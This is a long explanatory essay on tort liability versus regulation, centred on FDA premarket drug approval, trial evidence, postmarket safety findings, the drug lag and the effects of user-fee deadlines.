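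In Shavell's numerical example, parties could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard suited a party of average risk, so safer parties spent too much on care and more dangerous ones spent too little. Liability did better than this standard even when each party had only $70,000 in assets and victims sued 65% of the time. The standard did better when assets fell to $60,000 and victims sued 50% of the time. Liability can therefore do better than a regulator who cannot distinguish one company from another, even when some victims never sue and some companies cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

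Shavell thought that people usually know more than officials about the dangers they create, as when a man cuts down a tree near his neighbor's garage. This is much less plausible for a new chemical. Inability to pay does not explain Massengill's case well, since the company survived the families' claims; the problem was that it did not know about the danger. The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to investigate only if it already suspects a danger. In an extension of Shavell's model, regulation can work better than liability even for companies that can pay, if the true risk is much higher than they believe. Shavell's explanation for why the regulator would not just tell companies what it knows was that the information may be too complex or technical to pass on easily.

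Agencies also know little about a new product at first. Premarket approval handles this better than the regulation in Shavell's model, a uniform order to install a particular device, because the company must produce the evidence and the agency judges each product on its own file. But the demand for evidence is still fairly uniform, so a company with a harmless drug may have to run expensive trials to prove what it already had good reason to believe.

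### Harm that nobody sues over

Even a company with ample assets will skip a worthwhile precaution if its victims probably won't sue. Shavell gave several reasons why they might not. A person with lung cancer may have no way to tell whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. The illness may appear decades after the exposure. The harm may also be spread across so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worth the trouble.

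Lawyers can combine many small claims into one case, so liability can sometimes address harm spread across many people. But combining claims doesn't help people who don't know what made them ill. If ten thousand patients have liver damage that could have come from alcohol, a virus or a capsule, they still have to show which of them the capsule injured, or at least that it caused the cases beyond the expected number. Statistics may show that there were more cases than expected without identifying anyone the capsule injured.

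*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates two problems that economists often treated as one: a company that cannot pay damages and a company that escapes suit. The distinction matters because higher damages can offset a low chance of suit but have no effect on a company that has already run out of money.

### Checking everyone or only the accidents

One inherent advantage of liability over regulation is that courts examine a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. Suppose a $2,000 system cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. Since a fire does $100,000 of harm, the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator has to spend that on every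 restaurant. Under negligence, restaurants install the systems anyway to avoid paying damages, and a court has to check only the 1% that have a fire, at an average cost of $5 per restaurant.

Shavell's model can be criticized for assuming that a lawsuit costs the same as an inspection, when it costs far more. But on these figures, a court case could cost $50,000 before the average cost of liability reached the $500 cost of universal inspection.

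The regulator could also inspect at random. If the fine were $100,000, equal to the damages for a fire, the regulator would have to visit slightly more than one restaurant in fifty to make the $2,000 sprinkler system worth buying. The average cost then falls to about $10, which is still twice the cost under negligence. Negligence costs less because sprinklers reduce the number of fires that courts must investigate but not the number of visits that inspectors must make. Shavell adds that having fewer cases lets courts examine each one in more detail than inspectors could under a fire code.

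*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), concludes that tort law is the better tool for very improbable events because it may be cheaper to run. That seems right for restaurant fires, but it is bad advice when an improbable event would cause several times more damage than the company could pay for. Tort law would then save money on enforcement but give the company little reason to take care.

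Donald Wittman described the choice in 1977 as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. An inspector who checks a restaurant for sprinklers monitors an input to safety, and a court that hears a case about a fire monitors the output. Monitoring outputs leaves the restaurant free to find a cheaper way of preventing fires. It works poorly if the output is hard to observe or to connect with its cause, as with liver damage in people who took a capsule years ago. The manufacturer's animal tests and factory records, which are inputs, are far easier to check.

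### Pressure on courts and on regulators

Shavell's models assume that courts and agencies are honest. In a 2003 article, Glaeser and Shleifer assumed instead that a company can escape either system if it spends enough, for example by bribing or threatening the people in charge, or by delaying a case until the other side gives up.

Liability gives a company more reason to corrupt enforcement than rules about precautions do, because it imposes large payments on rare occasions. In the worked example, a company with $100 million in assets would gain up to that sum by corrupting the trial after an accident, but only $0.5 million by corrupting an inspector who checks for the precaution. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that liability works best where the courts are hard to subvert. Where courts are easier to subvert, rules about precautions work better. Where corruption is extreme, having no rules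 may be best, since companies would waste money evading them.

Glaeser and Shleifer used this to explain why Americans turned from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. By their account, large companies of the period bribed judges and juries, helped choose who sat on the bench, and used better lawyers to wear out opponents. In Minneapolis, someone offered a jury foreman $28,000 to quit and hired a thug from Chicago to kill him. The most useful evidence comes from studies they cite, which suggest that the families of workers who died in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and that some 40% received nothing.

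Low payments have other explanations, such as legal doctrines that favored employers, and Glaeser and Shleifer count having better lawyers, as well as bribery, as a way of subverting justice. Their theory also only partly fits the 1906 food and drug law, since the officials who enforced it still depended on the courts. In *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) later made a broader argument that depends less on corruption, which is that regulation is common because courts fail to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially.

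*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that neither method is always better, because regulators are as open to bias and subversion as judges. This objection is stronger for premarket approval. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument works for rules that require many small precautions, each hardly worth a bribe, but a decision on a new drug may be worth as much to the company as the verdict in a very large lawsuit. Merrell pressed Kelsey and her superiors for more than a year, though as far as the record shows it did not bribe anyone.

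Public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials as people with their own interests, gives a more general reason to distrust regulators. An industry may "capture" its regulator, so that the agency serves the companies it is supposed to control. A few companies each have a great deal at stake and can follow every decision, while millions of customers each have little at stake and mostly do not follow them. The agency also depends on the companies for information, and its staff may hope to work for them later. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors.

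Glaeser and Shleifer answer that the demand for regulation in the Progressive Era came from the public and populist politicians rather than from industry. This is a fair reply about the origins of the laws, but it explains little about how the agencies behaved afterward. Critics have also disagreed about who captures agencies. Robert Reich noted in *Warring Critiques of Regulation* that some blamed the regulated industries and others a "new class" of policy professionals. The industries would presumably push an agency toward lenient approvals for established companies, and the professionals toward more demanding rules. Capture is therefore a reason to examine how a particular agency behaves, and it weakens the case for approval only where the courts are harder to capture.

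### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages can pay for a new garage but cannot undo a death, and a company can cause a death before anyone has a chance to sue. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a railroad that went to court to stop miners from removing the pillars that held up the ground under its tracks. The judges agreed that damages awarded later would not be an adequate remedy when lives were at stake, but courts rarely order a company to stop an activity before it causes harm.

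If courts put a high enough value on a life and the company can pay, the prospect of damages may deter it from causing irreversible harm such as death, just as it deters it from destroying property. The incentive weakens if courts undervalue the loss or the harm exceeds the company's assets. The accident in the fourth row of the table is a hundred times worse than the one in the first row, but the company gains the same amount from preventing it because it can lose no more than its assets.

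Liability may also break down after harm to a whole society, because insurers may fail along with the company and the country's courts may be too damaged to handle the claims. Companies also learn from lawsuits against others in their industry how much a mistake can cost, but they learn this too late if the first mistake is the one that must be prevented.

These points favor regulating products before they cause harm, but they do not show that a regulator should refuse every product with a remote chance of disaster. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a useful drug.

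### Can insurance or punitive damages fix the incentive?

A government could let companies operate only if they carry insurance for the full harm they might do. Suppose a company with $10 million has to insure against a $100 million accident, and can take a precaution that costs $0.5 million. If the insurer can see whether the company takes the precaution, a fair premium is $2 million without it and $1 million with it. The company takes the precaution because spending $0.5 million saves it $1 million in premiums. It also pays for the remaining risk through its premium, and will close if the business is not worth that much.

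If the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, insurance weakens the company's incentive to take care. The premium is the same whether or not the company takes precautions, and its own money is no longer at risk. It might drop a $50,000 precaution that it would have taken to protect its $10 million. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that people with coverage would be careless.

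Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also noted that compulsory insurance can exclude people who cannot afford the premium even though their activity would do more good than harm. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets has a similar effect. Shavell's earlier example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was able and willing to pay the $100,000.

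Insurance seems least promising for new products, which have no claims history on which to base a premium. To tell a safe new drug from a dangerous one, an insurer would need much the same knowledge as a competent regulator, and would probably get it the same way, by demanding tests. An insurer's funds are also limited, so insurance only raises the level of harm beyond which liability no longer gives firms a reason to take more care.

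Punitive damages can make up for the chance that a company escapes suit. In the standard theory, which A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell developed in 1998, a court divides the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. A company that pays for one in four of its accidents should therefore pay four times the harm when it does. In the third row of the table, this raises the damages to $400 million. If the company can pay that much, it gains $1 million by taking the precaution. If it has only $100 million in assets, the larger award doesn't increase its gain from the precaution, so the company still skips it.

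The court must also know how often such harm goes unpunished, which is hardest to estimate for the hidden injuries that make the multiplier necessary. Requiring insurance against the larger award would help in theory, but several states do not let insurers cover punitive damages. In theory, the two remedies together can therefore restore the incentive when someone can afford to pay for the harm and someone can measure how often it occurs.

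### A drug, a meal and an additive

Shavell thought the law's actual choices matched his theory, though only "in a very approximate sense", and he acknowledged the influence of interest groups. Food and drug regulation provides a rough check on that claim.

| | New drug | Restaurant meal | New food additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Nobody until trials; then the company and specialist reviewers | The kitchen, though basic hygiene is common knowledge | Nobody until tests; then the company and toxicologists |
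| Could the seller pay? | Perhaps not, after mass use | Usually, except for a large outbreak | Perhaps not, after mass use |
| Would victims sue? | Often not, if the injury resembles a common illness | Often not, if the illness is mild or the source unclear | Rarely, if the harm is slow |
| Cost of checking before sale | High per product, but there are few products | Absurd for each meal, modest for each kitchen | Moderate per product |
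| What the theory favors | Approval | Hygiene rules and inspections, with liability | Approval, except for familiar ingredients |

The case for requiring approval before a drug is sold is weakest when the harm is quick and obvious, as with the elixir. It is stronger for the sleeping capsule, because its maker might never face most of the liability claims.

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent for restaurants. A diner who falls ill the next day may have eaten in three places and thrown away the evidence, and few people hire a lawyer over one night of illness. Liability alone would therefore leave restaurants too careless, but that doesn't justify having an official approve each dish. A general rule with occasional inspections uses both the regulator's knowledge of safe storage temperatures and the cook's knowledge of what is in the refrigerator today.

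The economic case for review before sale is at least as strong for a food additive as for a medicine, yet the law follows it least closely for additives. Someone who eats small amounts of a preservative in dozens of products for thirty years will probably never connect it with a disease, so even a rich company may face almost no threat of a suit. Delay also harms the public less than it does with a drug, since few people urgently need a new emulsifier. The GRAS exemption makes sense for vinegar, whose effects are common knowledge. But it also lets a company decide whether a new substance is safe, even though this is where the company has least to fear from being wrong.

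## What testing before sale can and cannot show

The case for requiring approval before drugs are sold assumes that a regulator can learn something useful about a drug that few people have used. The regulator relies mainly on experiments that the company runs and pays for. These experiments are good at showing whether a drug works and what its common side effects are, but they often miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

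### From animals to an approved label

Before anyone takes the sleeping capsule, the company gives repeated doses to animals, usually a rodent and one other species, and examines their organs for damage. The results help it choose a safe first dose for people. Human trials, which normally have three phases, can begin after the FDA's thirty-day wait if an ethics committee agrees.

| Phase | Typical number of people | What the company wants to learn |
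|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | How the body handles the capsule and what doses people tolerate |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to help, and at what dose |
| 3 | Several hundred to about 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing drug, and which side effects are common |

Approval rests mainly on "pivotal" trials, which are usually in phase 3. Insomnia often improves without treatment, and some people sleep better after taking any pill they believe in. A pivotal trial therefore needs a control group, which might take an identical capsule with no drug in it. A computer assigns patients to the two groups at random so the worst sleepers don't all end up in one group. The trial is also "blind", meaning neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of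 Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, explains that such controls separate the drug's effect from changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

The company must also choose its primary endpoint, the main result by which it will judge the drug, before it sees the data. For the capsule, this might be the average time patients take to fall asleep after four weeks of treatment. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If the company could pick the best of twenty unrelated measures afterward, the chance would be about 40%.

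FDA reviewers then examine the data and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. For the drugs approved from 2001 through 2010, this review took a median of 311 days, according to Healio (2017). If the FDA approves the capsule, it also approves a label that lists the capsule's uses, doses and known risks. The label is one of the main ways doctors learn about trial results.

### One trial or two

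The FDA long interpreted the legal requirement for "substantial evidence" as generally calling for at least two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress said that one trial plus confirmatory evidence could be enough, and relying on a single trial became common well before it was official policy. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 have most often been based on one study.

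In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then two of the FDA's top officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would be the new default for drug approval. They conceded that a second trial cuts an inert substance's chance of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that companies now know much more about how their drugs act in the body, and that two badly designed trials can both mislead. The agency might still require a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear.

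A second trial adds more protection when fewer of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial detects a drug that works 90% of the time. If only 100 of the drugs work, one trial each will produce 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so a fifth of the successful drugs will be useless. Requiring two successful trials would cut that share to less than 1%, but would also reject 19 good drugs instead of 10. If 500 of the drugs work, fewer than 3% of the successes will be false even with one trial. Prasad and Makary's argument is therefore much stronger for a drug that corrects a known genetic defect than for one whose makers are largely guessing.

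Under the June draft guidance, which does not bind the FDA, a single trial should generally be highly persuasive or have strong support from other evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Lawyers told STAT that it was unclear whether the agency could ignore the two-trial standard altogether (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Former senior FDA officials also objected to how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

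### Why a veto produces evidence

A company can run careful trials voluntarily, but it has little reason to pay for one that might hurt its sales. Before the efficacy rule of 1962, companies sold many drugs for years without good evidence that they worked.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, working paper 2009, journal version 2010) models how a veto changes this. Neither the company nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, though the company has a better estimate. The company can run up to two tests, each of which costs money and either succeeds or fails. The regulator sees the results.

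Suppose a company's knowledge of its capsule is equivalent to ten past tests with four successes, so it estimates the capsule's quality at 40%. The regulator requires at least 41%. One more success would raise the estimate to 5 in 11, or about 45%. A company with a weaker capsule, starting from three successes in ten, would need two more successes in a row to reach 5 in 12, or about 42%.

Testing does not improve the capsule, and on average it does not change the company's estimate, so a company that was free to sell would skip the expense. If a regulator can veto the sale, the company pays for tests because it can't get approval without them. A company with a weak product may give up after a failed test.

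Buyers benefit because they are less uncertain about the quality of the products on sale. In the model, they switch sooner to better products, and to cheaper ones of equal quality. Approval could therefore increase the use of good drugs even if it kept few bad ones off the market. Carpenter and colleagues argue that studies that count only the safety benefits of regulation miss this effect.

The model leaves out many of the costs of approval, and it assumes that tests are unbiased and that buyers learn the results. In practice, companies can design tests that favor their products. Prasad and Makary note that critics have faulted the FDA for letting companies compare new drugs with treatments that American patients no longer use. The model also leaves out sudden disasters, which its authors call the "exploding toaster" problem. It therefore supports approval more as a source of information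 than as protection against catastrophe.

### Could certification do the same?

Some economists accept that buyers need the information that testing provides but would remove the FDA's power to block sales. The FDA or a private laboratory would test drugs and publish its verdict, and doctors and patients could still choose uncertified drugs. Makers of good drugs would have a reason to seek certification because buyers would distrust drugs without it. The International Center for Law & Economics also discusses contracts, reputation and online ratings as alternatives to consumer-protection law.

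Off-label prescribing may be the best evidence that medicine could work without an FDA veto. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors can generally prescribe it for others that the agency has never reviewed. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has argued that medicine already works without a veto for these uses, since doctors rely on journals and colleagues instead. But these drugs have already passed safety tests for their first use, and the veto forced companies to run those tests.

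Reputation would be a poor guide to the safety of an insomnia capsule that injures one user in 5,000, because thousands of satisfied customers would recommend it before anyone noticed a pattern. Many would recommend it even if it did nothing, since their insomnia would have improved anyway. Reputation works well for restaurants and hotels because customers can judge what they got.

Certification is a more serious alternative, but its record is not encouraging where no regulator can veto a sale. The American Medical Association's voluntary standards did not stop Massengill from selling its elixir. Private quality seals on dietary supplements mostly confirm what is in the bottle, not whether it works. Certification would probably work better for expensive drugs, because insurers could refuse to pay for uncertified ones, but for many patients that refusal would amount to a veto.

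### The limits of a clean result

If n patients take a drug in trials and the true rate of a particular harm is p, the chance that none of them suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the trials find no cases, the highest plausible rate by the usual 95% standard is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Patients treated, with no cases | Highest plausible rate | Cases at that rate among 10 million users |
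|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 300,000 |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 50,000 |
| 1,700 | 1 in 570 | 18,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The true rate could be much lower than the one in the table, or zero, but the trial can't show that. Only people who take the drug count toward n, so n is 1,500 in a trial of 3,000 patients if half of them take a placebo.

Most new drugs fall in the upper rows. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, says that 300 to 600 patients treated for six months are usually adequate and accepts as few as 100 treated for a year. The median new medicine in a sample approved in Europe during the 2000s had about 1,700 patients in its trials, and the median medicine for a rare disease had fewer than 450.

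If the sleeping capsule damages the liver of one user in 5,000, there is a 55% chance that none of 3,000 treated patients will be affected. The company would need to treat about 15,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and reviewers might reasonably blame a single case on something else.

The 3/n rule is also optimistic because it assumes doctors will recognize the harm as soon as they see it. They often won't if the drug raises the risk of a common illness, as the painkiller Vioxx did with heart attacks. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and a drug raises this to 1.5%. A trial would need roughly 15,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among 10 million users, the drug would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks.

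A second pivotal trial provides more evidence about safety as well as effectiveness because it adds patients. The FDA acknowledges in its 2026 draft that trials large enough to prove a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe, and that the company may then need a larger, longer or additional trial.

### Patients and uses outside the trial

The arithmetic also holds only if the people in the trial resemble later users. Companies often exclude pregnant women, frail older people and patients with other serious illnesses, partly to protect them and partly because a more uniform group gives clearer results. If the capsule's trials exclude heavy drinkers, they may miss the people whose livers are most at risk. Even a thalidomide trial with 100,000 patients would not have revealed the birth defects if none of the patients had been pregnant.

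Time is another limit. Most pivotal trials enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, but someone may take a blood pressure drug for thirty years.

Many trials also measure a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or other sign that stands in for what patients care about. Surrogates can produce results years sooner, and they sometimes predict the outcome correctly. Prasad and Makary cite the leukemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and which greatly improved survival. But in the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. When researchers later ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

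Off-label use extends a drug to patients and combinations that the trials never covered. In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed two approved appetite suppressants together as "fen-phen", a combination that the FDA had not approved. The maker withdrew one of them, fenfluramine, in 1997 after reports of heart valve damage.

### What emerges after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often serious safety concerns appear after approval. They took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and followed them until February 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed" warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications to doctors and the public.

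PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports that 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one such event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biologics (medicines such as vaccines and antibodies) and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline.

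Most of the drugs in that third stayed on sale because their benefits still seemed to outweigh the newly discovered risks, so these figures do not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve them. But doctors had prescribed them for years without knowing about the risks, and the study could count only problems that someone eventually noticed.

Withdrawals were somewhat more common in Canada. Of the 528 new drugs approved there from 1990 through 2009, 22 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. The figures also depend on which safety actions researchers count. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that 69% of the rare-disease drugs it studied had some safety-related change to their labels, but only 14.5% had a boxed warning or a suspension of sales.

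### Studies promised for later

Regulators try to fill these gaps with postmarket surveillance, the collection of evidence about a product's harms once it is on sale. Companies must send the FDA any reports of harm they receive, and doctors and patients can report directly. These reports can reveal an unusual injury quickly, but they are much less useful for detecting whether a drug causes more cases of a common illness, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. The FDA also searches insurance and medical records, which show how many people took the drug but not always why the people who took it differ from the people who did not.

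The FDA can also require a company to run further studies after approval. It did so for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 through 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that, of about 600 studies the FDA had requested in 2009 and 2010, companies had finished just over half after five or six years and had not started a fifth of them.

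Accelerated approval relies most heavily on evidence gathered after approval. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on their effect on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit. This gives dying patients earlier access to a promising drug, but some will take a drug that does not help.

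The record for cancer drugs is mixed. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 through 2020. The FDA had since converted 33 to traditional approval, 11 had left the market, and 8 were still pending. Only two of the withdrawals were for safety reasons.

The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale, because the company is earning money from it and patients may object to losing it. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In late 2022 Congress made it easier to withdraw accelerated approvals and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting one.

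## What approval costs: delay, expense and lost products

Larger and longer trials would reveal more of a drug's harms before it went on sale. They would also make patients wait longer for good drugs, and companies would abandon some drugs they could no longer afford to develop. An agency that can block sales can therefore make two kinds of error. It can approve a product whose harms exceed its benefits, or it can refuse or delay one whose benefits exceed its harms.

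Delay counts as an error even if the agency eventually makes the right decision. If a heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year, a review that takes a year longer than necessary leads to 5,000 deaths the drug would have prevented. With a given amount of evidence, an agency can usually reduce wrongful approvals only by wrongly refusing or delaying more drugs, and vice versa. For example, it could rule out wrongful approvals by refusing every drug, but patients would then get none of the drugs that work.

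### Which error regulators fear more

Critics of the FDA often argue that it worries too much about wrongly approving drugs. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market group FEE, gives the usual reason. When the agency approves a bad drug, journalists can find some of the victims and write about them. When it keeps out a good one, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved, so their deaths form an "invisible graveyard". FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that he knew of no congressional committee that had ever investigated a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

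The argument is weaker when patients know what they are missing. In October 1988 a large crowd of AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Reporters and politicians can easily find people with a fatal disease who are following the trials of a new drug.

Four years later Congress gave the agency a financial reason to hurry. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for most new drugs was at first twelve months and later ten, and for "priority" drugs, which promise a real advance, it is six. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes incentives nearly opposite to those in the graveyard argument. A missed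 deadline is visible at once and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff, while the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

The FDA has also approved drugs that its advisers opposed. In 2021 it granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an expensive treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, because the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain. Patient groups had campaigned for the drug, but Doctors for America, a physicians' advocacy group, objected that nobody had validated this surrogate measure and that the agency's advisory committee had raised concerns. Its maker discontinued the drug in 2024.

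The FDA probably fears blame, but whether that fear leads it to delay a drug or approve it depends on who is watching. Excessive delay seems most likely when patients are scattered or do not know that a useful drug is under review, and nobody campaigns for a drug that a company decided not to develop.

### Peltzman's estimate

In a 1973 article on the Drug Amendments of 1962, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure these hidden losses. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that no company had sold before, and other new products, most of which combined existing ingredients.

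| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments. He used data from before 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, then projected that relation forward. In the projection, companies kept introducing drugs at about the old rate, so he attributed the gap between the projected and actual numbers to the law.

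Peltzman then put a value on the missing drugs. A patient who would have paid $10 for a drug but bought it for $6 gained $4, which economists call consumer surplus. He estimated this surplus from the prices and sales of the new drugs that did appear.

He weighed this loss against the money that buyers no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had often prescribed new drugs that did not work, sales of those drugs would have fallen as doctors found out. After 1962, such declines should have become rarer. He found little change and concluded that the amendments had not much reduced the share of useless drugs.

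Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, summarizes Peltzman's results. He found that the amendments and the FDA's enforcement of them halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. Weaker competition cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices, and the net loss from sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented was $300 million to $400 million a year. He compared the overall burden to a 5% to 10% tax on every prescription.

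*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) soon criticized his article in the same journal. Several objections have mattered in the wider debate.

The decline in new drugs began before the 1962 law. The number of new chemical entities peaked in 1959 and had already fallen considerably by 1962, though the four-year averages in the table don't show this. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries after the many antibiotics and hormones of the 1940s and 1950s. If so, a projection from the boom years would predict too many drugs for the 1960s.

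Peltzman's analysis of useless drugs is also hard to accept, because it assumes that doctors could tell from experience which drugs worked. The later review of older drugs showed that they often could not. Some of the drugs that never reached the market after 1962 would presumably have been useless too. FDA officials maintained that the number of important new drugs had held roughly steady, though that number depends on who decides which drugs are important.

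### The drug lag

Comparing the United States with other countries is a better test than a projection, because all of them had the same science. New drugs also became rarer in Europe during the 1960s, so American law cannot explain the whole decline in the United States.

Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. If the two industries were otherwise alike, American rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, on top of a threefold rise from other causes. This supports Peltzman's view that the amendments significantly harmed innovation, but not his assumption that they caused the entire shortfall.

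Drugs that did reach Americans often reached them late. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared Britain and the United States from 1962 through 1971 and found that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics called the delay the "drug lag". It probably did the most harm in heart disease, where British doctors had several beta-blockers years before American doctors did. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

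Practolol is an awkward example, though, because British doctors found in the mid-1970s that it damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use. A cautious regulator had spared Americans those injuries but had also delayed their access to safer beta-blockers that protected the heart just as well.

The lag has since reversed. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), other countries were first to approve 70% of new medicines when Congress passed the user-fee law in 1992, and the United States is now first for about 70%. The median time to approval is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, whereas reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the law, credits user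 fees alone. The fees surely helped, but companies also have a strong reason to apply first in the United States, where they can charge the highest prices.

The old lag disappeared while the FDA still had a veto and required evidence of efficacy, so requiring approval did not make the lag unavoidable. Part of the delay came from having too few people to read the applications.

### Did faster review make drugs less safe?

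KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales to value this earlier access, and estimated that it saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion and producers $7 billion to $11 billion.

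To estimate the harm, they counted the drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They blamed the law for all of these withdrawals and assumed the drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life, which they called "an extreme upper bound".

Philipson and colleagues' estimate of the harm was not an upper bound, because it relied on injury reports sent to the FDA, which miss most cases. For the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, those reports implied 1,349 deaths. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues instead used medical records from a California health plan. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. Another FDA official dismissed such deaths as the product of a mathematical model.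 But if the lower figure is right, about 38,700 people died. At the 16.2 years of life that Philipson and colleagues estimated were lost with each such death, Vioxx alone would account for about 627,000 lost years, twice their highest estimate of the gain from faster review.

Faster review may not have been to blame for the harm from Vioxx, because a slower review of the same file might well have missed the heart attacks. Only a very large trial could have revealed them. If the review had taken a year longer and Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, Americans might have avoided about a fifth of the harm, or 125,000 lost years of life, which is close to the low estimate of the user-fee law's total gains. If the evidence against the drug had also arrived a year later, the delay would have saved nobody. Any estimate of the law's net effect therefore depends heavily on assumptions about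 this one drug.

Deadlines may also compromise safety. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA could not reproduce their numbers, and an agency deputy director said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

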